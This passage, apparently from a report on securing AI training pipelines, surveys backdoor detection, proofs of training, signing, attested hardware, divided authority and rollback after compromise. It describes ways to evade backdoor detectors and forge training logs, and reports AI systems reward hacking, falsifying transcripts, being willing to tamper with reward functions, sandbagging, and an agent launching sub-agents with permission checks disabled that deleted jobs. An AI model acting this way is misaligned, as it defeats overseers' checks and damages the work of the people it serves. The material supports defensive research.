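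Researchers measured all of these detection rates on backdoors they had planted themselves, and the rates can depend strongly on how they planted them. In one TrojAI round, the triggers in the official test models worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated these models from clean ones. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, some of the same detectors did much worse, and the weakest was close to random guessing. In another round, on question answering, the detectors lost little accuracy. Less reliable triggers matter because an attacker who can try many times may be satisfied with one that works only occasionally.

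Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found similar differences among 56 models with hidden behaviours. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and further training not to confess made auditing harder still. Some test models may also lack the hidden beliefs or goals that researchers attribute to them. *Did you lie?* (2026) quotes one team's admission that its models, trained to underperform deliberately, probably didn't think of themselves as doing so. A detector that works on such a model may be recognising only a learned pattern of wording.

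Real models also have accidental flaws that resemble backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grass, and they found that attackers could exploit some flaws of this kind. Flagging such a flaw counts as a false alarm in a test that uses planted backdoors. A defender may still want to fix the flaw in practice, but can't infer from it that anyone tampered with the training.

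The most important difference is that a real attacker may know which detector the defender uses. Khilar tested this by adding the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The detector then failed on every model, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of each model, so a revised test might recover it. But an attacker who knew the revised test could train against that too.

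## Proving that a training run was carried out as declared

A developer can also try to show directly that a run followed its declared code, data and settings. The simplest evidence is a signed record. Stronger evidence comes from re-running parts of the training, using hardware that reports what it ran, or proving mathematically that every update was computed correctly.

### Signatures and provenance

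A hash exposes later changes to a file, and a digital signature shows whose key signed it. A model has many files, so the signing software first lists each file's path and hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, and then signs the list.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed those exact bytes. A dataset may have been poisoned, or a checkpoint backdoored, before it was signed. Signing helps when the item was sound when it was signed and the attacker doesn't have the key, for instance when someone replaces a stored checkpoint.

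*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described a common signature format for models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. By July 2026, Nvidia was signing every new model on its hub and Kaggle was adding signatures at upload, according to OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). Signed datasets were still only planned, as was a single file combining a model's signature with other claims, such as its test score.

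Provenance records describe how an item was made. For ordinary software, the main standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its Build track has three levels above Level 0, which has no requirements.

| Level | What the system that builds the software must do | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record how it built the package | Against mistakes; the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | Run as a hosted service and sign the record itself | Against tampering after the build |
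| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of their reach | Against tampering during the build, including by insiders |

Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary is based on the same reasoning. The current version, 1.2, also has a separate track for how developers review and approve source code changes.

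An attack in May 2026 showed that malicious software can carry a valid build record. Attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that the TanStack files carried valid signed provenance naming the correct repository and build process. The attackers' code had run inside the legitimate build and taken its signing credentials. The build system met only SLSA level 2, though some reports said level 3, and proper isolation would have blocked this route. Even level 3 shows only that the system faithfully turned the source into a package, and the source could still be malicious.

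A training run is like a software build that takes in code and data and produces weights. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what the record of a run should contain: dataset versions and sampling rules, code, software environment, optimiser settings, random seeds, hardware, and hashes of the logs and outputs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training job itself and signs such a record, so the engineer who submits the job doesn't write it. The prototype handles only fairly simple models for tabular and image data. In either case, anyone who doesn't trust the platform needs another way to check that the listed code and data produced the weights.

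### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the record by repeating some of the work. The trainer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and logs the settings and the examples in each batch. A verifier loads checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares the result $W'_{t+k}$ with the checkpoint the trainer saved:

$$d(W_{t+k},\,W'_{t+k})<\delta$$

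Here $d$ is a distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is the difference the verifier will tolerate.

A successful check proves that, for the segments the verifier reran, training from one saved checkpoint with the declared code and data produces roughly the next checkpoint. Rerunning segments can expose altered loss code or a batch loader that returned the wrong examples, provided the verifier uses clean copies of the code and data. A verifier who installs the same compromised package will reproduce the tampering.

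Repeating every training step would take as much compute as the original run, so a verifier can repeat a random sample instead. Re-running 10% of the steps has a $1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ chance of catching at least one of five altered steps. With 22 altered steps the chance is 90%, but with one it is only 10%. Spot checks therefore work much better against an attacker who has to keep interfering than against one who edits the weights once. The verifier must also choose the sample after the trainer has committed to the log, or the attacker can avoid the steps that will be checked.

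Jia and colleagues designed the method for ownership disputes and outsourced training. The typical attacker they consider has someone else's finished model and wants to fabricate a plausible log with less computation than training would take. An attacker with covert access may not need to fabricate anything, because honest training on a dataset poisoned before the run starts produces a valid log.

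### How forged logs passed

The original method saved time by checking only the largest updates in each epoch, on the theory that forged logs would contain big jumps. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) points out that this lets the forger decide what the verifier checks. The forger can include a few genuine large updates for the verifier to check and keep the false ones small enough to be skipped.

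An earlier attack exploited the tolerance $\delta$. The forger draws a line from some starting weights to the stolen model, saves points along it as checkpoints, and alters the training examples so that training on them hardly moves the weights. Because neighbouring points are very close together, each re-run ends within the tolerance of the next checkpoint. Fang and colleagues found that this worked only with generous settings. On CIFAR-100, the forger had assumed 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, and the attack failed when they cut both figures by a factor of ten. Their own attacks worked across different settings and needed a fraction of the computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of the scheme without a better understanding of how deep learning models train.

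Re-running is still used despite these attacks. *SciCheck* (2026) adapts the idea for scientists who want to show that a reported model came from the stated procedure.

### Testing what the model remembers

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's checks address a harder version of the problem, in which a dishonest trainer may spend any practical amount of computing power to hide what data it used. Besides fixing the order of the examples, their data-derived seed prevents a forger from choosing convenient starting weights. They also test whether each checkpoint remembers the examples it supposedly just learned from. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the memorisation score is

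$$\mathcal{M}(d,W)=\text{mean loss on held-out text}-\text{loss on } d$$

If the loss is 3.2 on held-out text and 3.0 on an example, the example's score is 0.2. The score should jump at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on that example. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the compute needed for training.

Choi and colleagues tried four kinds of false record, mainly on a language model with 124 million weights.

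| False record | Result |
|---|---|
| Joins the first part of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and the later checkpoints don't remember the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | The invented checkpoints don't remember the data assigned to them |
| Claims data that the model never saw | The test detected even small omissions |
| Leaves out data that the model did see | The memorisation test missed it; re-running the affected segment exposed it |

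The last of these matters most for poisoning. A verifier can't test whether a model remembers undisclosed examples. Large additions in one segment moved the weights unusually far, which showed the verifier which segment to re-run. An attacker could hide that sign by leaving out some declared examples to make room for the secret ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss modest additions confined to a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Passing the tests is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on most of the declared data, but weak evidence that it was trained on nothing else.

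### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* is better suited to finding secret additions because it records every update. Each record contains a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights in between. The system also repeats a random 1% of updates during training and compares the results.

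This lengthened training by at most 19% for a model with 2 billion weights on two processors. In tests on smaller models, the system detected undeclared data almost every time when there was enough to poison a model. However, those tests spread the extra data evenly through training. If 250 undeclared documents each fell in a different update, replaying 1% of updates would catch at least one 92% of the time. If they all fell in ten updates, the chance would be under 10%, though packing them so densely might also weaken the poison.

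Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the scripts, data, memory and storage, but can't forge the behaviour of a small, deliberately scrambled program that signs the records. This is a strong assumption, because the program runs on the trainer's own machine. They also describe a version that replaces this assumption with cryptographic proofs, but the fast implementation they measured relies on the scrambled program.

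### Why honest runs differ

Two training runs with the same code, data and seeds can end with slightly different weights even if nobody tampers with either run. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Different processors split up long sums differently, and training carries each small discrepancy into later steps.

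Proof-of-learning needs its tolerance $\delta$ to allow for rounding errors, but an attacker can hide changes inside it. The verifier starts each check from a saved checkpoint, so discrepancies don't build up from one check to the next, but the attacker's changes can still build up in the weights. Over 1,000 segments, random rounding errors of size $e$ in unrelated directions add up to about $32e$. Deliberate changes of the same size, all in one direction, could add up to as much as $1{,}000e$, although later training may undo some of them. Fang and colleagues suggest checking the direction of the discrepancies as well as their size.

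In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh showed how to remove the differences between processors' results. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded any number very close to a rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer gets 1.00501 and rounds it up to 1.01, while the auditor's processor gets 1.00499, which would normally round down to 1.00. The auditor follows the record and also uses 1.01. With this method, they reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

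Once honest runs match exactly, the auditor can compare hashes and treat any difference as an error or tampering. If two complete runs disagree, the parties can find the first differing step by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. A dishonest trainer could still falsify the rounding record, but the auditor can limit this by accepting a recorded choice only when their own number is also close to the rounding boundary. This leaves far less room for tampering than allowing a tolerance on all the weights. The main drawback is that a full audit repeats the whole run.

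### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer prove a statement about private data or weights without revealing them. The trainer first commits to the data and weights, then expresses the computation as equations in whole-number arithmetic and proves that the hidden values satisfy those equations.

Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training, consists of long sums. In the sumcheck protocol, the verifier can check a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ short rounds, or about a million terms in 20. In each round, the verifier sends a random number the trainer can't predict, so a false total has almost no chance of passing every round. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

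If the statement being proved includes the data, starting weights and update rule, a valid proof shows that every covered update followed the rule on the committed data, with no tolerance for an attacker to exploit. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that some systems prove only randomly chosen steps. Their chance of catching tampering depends on how many steps were altered and how many are proved. These proofs cover a whole-number version of the model, so the developer has to release that version's weights.

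*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, proving each update took under a second for a small network with 10 million weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, collected performance figures for later systems. One of these, VeriLoRA, proves LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights, while the earlier Kaizen proves ordinary training. The figures come from different hardware and security settings, so they allow only a rough comparison.

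| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | Each LoRA fine-tuning step | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes per step |
| Akgül and colleagues' system | Each LoRA fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

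VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. A fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take up to 69 hours to prove, which might be acceptable for an important model. At the same ratio, a month of pre-training would take about 82 years to prove on the same hardware. Memory is another obstacle, because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes in total, and fitted on a single processor only because the system handled one layer at a time.

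*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by proving much less. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the trainer can't adjust the model after seeing the test. The trainer then proves the model's score on that text. But the proof doesn't cover how the model was trained, and the test, like other held-out tests, would probably miss a backdoor.

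### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, hash the program as they load it, and issue a report containing the hash, signed with a key tied to the chip. A valid report proves that a genuine chip's key was used to sign a statement that the program was loaded. If the program also records hashes of its inputs and outputs, the report can link them to the run. It does not show whether the program or the data were sound.

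Attested hardware runs ordinary training code, so it avoids the heavy computation of a mathematical proof, and model size is much less of a limit. However, Xia and colleagues note that the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

Researchers have repeatedly broken that protection by extracting signing keys, which an attacker can use to forge reports that look genuine. In 2018, the Foreshadow attack extracted keys from Intel processors by exploiting the way they run instructions ahead of time. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory. It recovered keys from fully updated Intel machines, and those keys could also be used to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI processors.

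TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, and chip makers generally do not promise to protect against physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable if the attacker is a remote intruder, but less so for covert access, because the attacker may work at the data centre. Attested hardware therefore offers fairly good protection against someone who can only change software, and much less against someone who can open the machine.

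### Honest computation on dishonest inputs

None of these methods shows that the inputs were trustworthy. If an insider adds 250 poisoned documents before the developer commits to the dataset, a perfect proof will confirm that the model trained on exactly those documents. A proof can also be valid for a run that used false rewards, or tampered random numbers if the statement being proved lets the trainer choose them. Akgül and colleagues say that verifying training is hollow without credible claims about the data.

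Zero-knowledge proofs can make poisoned data harder to find, because they let the developer keep the dataset private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which auditors ask the developer to run a chosen test on the committed data and prove the result. The auditors could run a poison filter this way without reading the documents. The filter would still make its usual errors, including failing to catch poison such as Phantom Transfer.

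### What a reward record would need

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to the answers and scores in advance, so it has to add them to the record during the run. Nobody should be able to change or delete entries once they are added.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | What an auditor could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Its text and the rule that selected it | Check it against the declared order |
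| Answer | The full answer, tool results, random seed and hash of the checkpoint that wrote it | Generate the answer again, if the computation is reproducible |
| Automatic grader | Hashes of the reward model, tests, reference answers and test environment | Score the answer again on a separate system |
| Human rating | What each rater saw and each rater's signed vote | Recount the votes |
| Processing | The original score, later changes, crash flags and dropped groups | Recalculate the advantages |
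| Use | The update that used the score | Repeat that update |

A proof that a reward model produced a score also has to tie that score to its context. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VRMaaS* for companies that buy scores from an outside reward model. An ordinary proof remained valid after they substituted details such as the request the score belonged to. Their system ties the score to the prompt, answer, model weights, numerical settings and verification software, and it rejected every substitution they tried.

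For reward models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate and 2 to 5 seconds to check. Proving the scores for one group of 32 answers would take at least 27 minutes on the prototype, so a developer would probably have to prove only a random sample of the scores. Proofs of a model's output are getting faster, however. Xia and colleagues cite a vendor's report of a system that proves 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. Liao and colleagues say that their proofs don't show that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. To show that, the developer would need a similar record of the reward model's own training, going back to the preference data.

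Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge proofs can't, in general, cover computations that depend on outside answers, such as human ratings, unless the source signs each answer. Raters would therefore need to sign their votes before the votes reach any shared system. The signatures would stop someone from changing votes in the log, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest rater from signing a false vote.

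The record of the model's answer also has to come from outside the environment where the model acts. A proof that the grader scored the transcripts correctly would be valid even if agents had falsified those transcripts, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

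## Isolation, divided authority and what must still be trusted

A training record is of little use if an intruder who changes a reward can also edit the record. Defenders therefore try to divide a pipeline so that no single login, machine or person can make a change, approve it and control the evidence of it.

### Limiting what one login can change

Under least privilege, each person and program has only the permissions its task requires. An engineer who maintains the tests for coding problems, for example, can't edit the prompts, the optimiser or the saved checkpoints. Separate credentials for data, rewards and training code enforce this division, so someone who steals one login gets into only one part of the pipeline.

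AI agents need the same limits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's summary of the company's report, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because its monitoring didn't cover the sub-agents.

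Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree to a sensitive change. Its value depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose each engineer independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest.

| Engineers with access | Chance that at least one is dishonest | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3.6% |
| 300 | 95% | 80% |

Requiring a second engineer to approve each change greatly reduces the risk in a group of 30. A group of 300 probably includes at least two dishonest engineers, although they would still have to find each other. The risk also depends on how the system assigns approvers. If requesters can choose their own, one accomplice is enough. If the system picks at random from 29 colleagues, a single accomplice gets the request about 3% of the time, and otherwise the change goes to someone who isn't involved.

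Graders need protection from the model they score. The model can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code, with no network route to the grader, the reference answers or the stored scores. When the model finishes, a separate service copies the result to a grader on another machine. Grading may require running code the model wrote, and that code could attack the grader, so the tests should run in a disposable sandbox while a simpler program outside it assigns the score.

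Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test of what a model might do without such barriers. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Another language model simulated all the tool results, so the test is stronger evidence of willingness than of ability.

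Finally, the defender needs logs that people can add to but not edit. One method links each entry $e_i$ to the previous ones through a hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,e_i)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the defender has to keep copies of recent hashes on a system with different administrators.

Such a log protects only the records that reach it. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside feedback providers, with roughly 50,000 workers, used its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. ai.rud.is reports that the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic could still review the period because it had kept transcripts, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. This was an accident, but the same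 setting would be useful to an intruder. A single setting should therefore not be able to disable both a control and the record of whether that control is running.

### Tracing one false reward

In the earlier example of four answers, answer B was wrong, and someone changed its score from 0 to 1. Suppose an intruder with an engineer's stolen login wants to make the same change for every answer with a certain kind of flaw.

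| Stage | One login controls everything | Divided authority |
|---|---|---|
| Change the scoring code | The intruder edits the live code | A second engineer must approve, and the grader runs only the approved version |
| Add prompts that bring out the flaw | The same login works | The login can't write to the prompt data |
| Record the score | The intruder can also edit the database directly | The grader signs the score and adds it to the log |
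| Update the model | The training code accepts any stored score | The training code accepts only scores with a valid signature |
| Hide the change | The intruder restores the code and edits the records | The old code, approval and scores remain in the log |
| Check a sample later | The records may have no discrepancy left to find | A separate machine rescores the answers with the approved code |

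When authority is divided, the intruder's best option is probably to get a bad test approved. The grader then signs the false score as designed, and rescoring with the approved code gives the same result. To find the error, the defender needs a second grader that someone else wrote, or a reviewer who notices that the test is weak.

A deliberately weak test may not stand out, because accidentally weak ones are common. When Anthropic reviewed its production training environments in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings as false positives, and they could dismiss a warning about an attacker's changes in the same way.

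### Guidance on theft and guidance on integrity

The best-developed security framework for advanced models is about theft. RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 is the first meant to stop insiders and criminal syndicates, and it adds approval by several people for sensitive access. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by leading state groups. Level 5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, a standard RAND considered impossible to meet at the time.

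RAND limited its scope to the theft, copying or imitation of weights and expressly excluded integrity. A later RAND report extends the five levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, which also need to be kept secret. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has no equivalent framework, and recommend that NIST create voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance.

A thief has to move terabytes out of a data centre, while someone tampering with rewards may need to change only a few lines of code inside it. Some measures help against both, but others do almost nothing to prevent tampering.

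| Measure | Main purpose | Effect on tampering with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Prevent theft of weights | Almost none |
| Encryption of stored weights | Prevent theft of weights | Little, if the intruder uses an authorised login |
| Two-person approval to access weights | Prevent theft of weights | Useful only if it also covers changes to data, graders and training code |
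| Running only approved, signed code | Prevent theft and tampering | Blocks unapproved graders |
| Comparing machines with a known-good configuration | Find intrusions | Can expose altered software |
| Write-once storage and append-only logs | Protect integrity | Prevent the intruder from rewriting history |
| Planted test samples | Protect integrity | Can expose a weakened filter or grader |

The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. To protect data integrity, it recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes, so that no one party can alter the data undetected. The original developer or supplier signs each dataset, including data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. The agencies also suggest that buyers require suppliers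 to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data, although such a certificate can't cover undiscovered poisoning.

Banerjee and Aarne go further into the training process, proposing that several people authorise changes to datasets and filters, and that deployed models be independently verified to match an authorised checkpoint. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filters still work. If a filter normally catches 95% of these and someone has reduced that to 70%, it would miss about 30 in a batch of 100 instead of five. An insider who knows the samples could make the weakened filter still catch them, so the people who maintain the filter shouldn't choose them.

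They also propose splitting filtering among teams so that no insider understands the whole process. They acknowledge that this may lower the quality of the filters and concentrate power in the few people who do see everything.

The most demanding proposal is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into specific requirements and adds integrity and availability to its goals. All outside data would stay in a physically separate staging area until it passed automated screening, and people would review suspicious items. Systems with direct access to the weights would run only tested and signed code, and nobody could write code interactively on them. Models could still run research experiments, but in confined environments elsewhere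 on the isolated network.

They admit that the best available screening for poisoned data is inadequate against sophisticated attackers. The staging area still gives the defender a definite point at which to screen and record data, but it can't make the screening accurate.

Their draft builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. NIST also cites evidence that some insiders are visibly disgruntled and in conflict with colleagues before they commit crimes. ByteDance's account of its former intern is similar, but many unhappy employees are harmless, and NIST warns that using personnel records to look for these signs raises significant privacy concerns.

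### What developers have in place, and the cost

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described separated networks, a list of approved software for employee devices, and two-person approval for access to weights. People review code before it enters shared codebases. These hold most of the significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and their effect.

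Anthropic's security standard for weights does not cover state attackers with novel methods or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This second group probably includes many of the people best placed to tamper with training. According to ai.rud.is, the August report has the same exclusions and includes Anthropic's view that no leading developer yet meets the higher standard.

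By the end of August, Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Its October roadmap says that by January 2027 it wants to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of tampering by people or models. Anthropic already signs all internal token traffic, which has exposed one harmless glitch.

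The roadmap also reports that Anthropic stopped routinely checking a sample of its post-training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude. The check had found nothing that existing reviews missed, and a recent repeat again found nothing. The decision may be sensible, but a clean result is stronger evidence if someone has first shown that the check can catch planted faults.

After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes for work that runs model-generated or other untrusted code. The rule also covers software that a model's output could compromise, which probably includes many graders. OpenAI has also added network controls to isolate riskier work.

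Both companies have given up research time for security.

| Company | Reported interruption |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Froze changes to production reinforcement learning environments for about a month from April |
| Anthropic | Moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after the summer's incidents |
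| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release for two weeks |
| OpenAI | Put its largest planned training run on hold |

The OpenAI figures come from SecurityWeek, which attributes the delays partly to the incident and partly to signs that a forthcoming model might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic's freeze was mainly a response to reward hacking and faulty environments. The interruptions therefore can't be attributed entirely to keeping intruders out, and they don't measure the daily burden of approvals and isolated machines.

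RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would slow daily work or hinder collaboration. Some thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Anthropic has built prototype isolated environments to test how they affect productivity, and said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. More limited changes, such as separating graders from the models they score, look much easier to justify now.

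### When the checker may be compromised

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a working program, with two hidden changes. It added a secret way in when it compiled the Unix login program, and it added both changes again when it compiled a new copy of itself. The attacker could then remove every trace from the source code, and each new compiler would still be compromised.

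The argument has three premises:

1. The defender inspects source code but runs the program that a compiler made from it.
2. An attacker may have altered that compiler.
3. The altered compiler can recognise the programs it needs to change, including its own successors.

If all three are true, reading the source can't show that the working program is clean. Checking with another tool may not help either, because the same compiler may have built that tool. Thompson concluded that people can't fully trust code they didn't entirely create themselves.

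AI development has similar loops. A compromised model could write its successor's training data, grade its answers or review the code that trains it. Safety classifiers can also be poisoned. Anthropic used earlier Claude models to conduct and score parts of its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. It trusts them mainly because of dozens of hours of human review, and partly because they have behaved consistently in use. This is reasonable evidence that the auditors generally work, but both checks could miss a secret loyalty that appears only when they assess a successor.

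Human review is also limited in places. In February, the Claude model that monitored Anthropic's internal coding agents raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other Claude models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

David A. Wheeler's reply to Thompson, which he developed in a 2005 paper and his 2009 doctoral thesis, uses an independent compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $S$ its source code and $T$ a compiler from an unrelated source. In the simplest case, the defender builds the compiler twice:

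$$X_1=T(S), \qquad X_2=X_1(S)$$

$X_1$ may contain different machine code from $A$, because a different compiler produced it. But if both are faithful to $S$, they should behave the same way, so compiling $S$ with either should give identical files. The defender compares $X_2$ with $A$, and if they match, $A$ corresponds to its source. $T$ only has to compile $S$ correctly and not contain the same hidden changes. Compilation must also be exactly repeatable, and the machine that runs the comparison must be sound.

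Wheeler's method applies directly to the compilers used to build training software, and it extends to exactly repeatable training runs. A defender could run the same data, code and seeds on independently built software and processors from another supplier, then compare the final weights. A match would mean that neither system had altered the run, unless both had altered it in the same way. However, this requires a second run, and researchers have demonstrated exact repetition across different processors only on small models.

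The reply is much weaker when a model produces the data or rewards, because Wheeler's method relies on an exact match. Two judge models from different developers won't give identical scores, even if neither has been compromised. If they normally disagree on 5% of answers, a set of 10,000 will contain about 500 disagreements, and 50 false scores could easily go unnoticed among them. The judges may also share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same public data. Independent judges are still worth using despite these limits.

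Like a proof of training, even an exact match can't show that the source code or the data were sound.

### The assumptions that remain

Wheeler's method replaces trust in one tool with the assumption that an attacker hasn't compromised two unrelated tools in the same way. The other measures also depend on assumptions that the defender can make safer but can't remove.

| Assumption | What fails if it is false | How to reduce the risk |
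|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is honest and attentive | A harmful change gets a valid approval and signature | Assign reviewers at random and test them with planted faults |
| The people who approve changes don't collude | Two-person approval gives no more protection than one person's decision | Rotate duties, limit access and use reviewers from different teams |
| Separate systems are really separate | One administrator can change the rewards and their records | Use different administrators and login services |
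| The starting point is clean | Later checks confirm faithful training from compromised data, code or weights | Rebuild from independent sources |
| The hardware is sound | Isolation, signatures and attestation can all fail together | Inspect components and repeat important work on different hardware |

It is easy to overestimate how much protection separate accounts provide when they share a login service. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of taking over any one account. Requiring two independent accounts reduces the chance of success to 1%. If both accounts use a login service that the intruder has a 2% chance of taking over, the total rises to about 3%, and most of that risk comes from the shared service.

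Hardware security is the hardest assumption for a developer to check alone. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism. They recommend diverse suppliers where possible, but few companies make advanced AI processors. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough to stop the strongest state attackers without government help.

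### How far back to rebuild

After discovering an intruder, the defender has to find the last state that the intruder couldn't have affected. The date of discovery is little help in finding it. Suppose an intruder enters on day 40 of a training run, starts changing rewards on day 60 and is caught on day 100.

If reliable logs show when the first false reward was used, the defender can restart from the last checkpoint before day 60 and lose about 40 days of training. If they show only when the intruder entered, the restart point moves back to day 40. If the intruder could edit the logs, or nobody knows when the access began, the only safe choice may be to start again. Even that fails if the original dataset or base model was compromised, because the new run would inherit the problem.

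A short rollback can work when the fault is visible. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that hadn't mentioned one. The cause was reward hacking, not an intruder, and the company could return to a checkpoint from before the model learned the habit. A backdoor with no visible effect until triggered would not show when it was introduced, so developers would not know how far to roll back.

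The defender must also remove the intruder's access and rebuild the training software on clean machines before restarting. Otherwise the same person or altered package could compromise the new run. Restoring an old checkpoint is safer than fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data, since several of the backdoors described earlier survived fine-tuning of this kind.

Anything made with the affected model is suspect too, including synthetic data, reward scores, merged models and code. Provenance records let the defender identify these items and rebuild only those. Without them, the damage is much harder to contain. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical attack on a coding model, the developer discovers the compromise nine months after release. By then the model has written nearly all new code. Governments and companies have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell which parts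 are safe.
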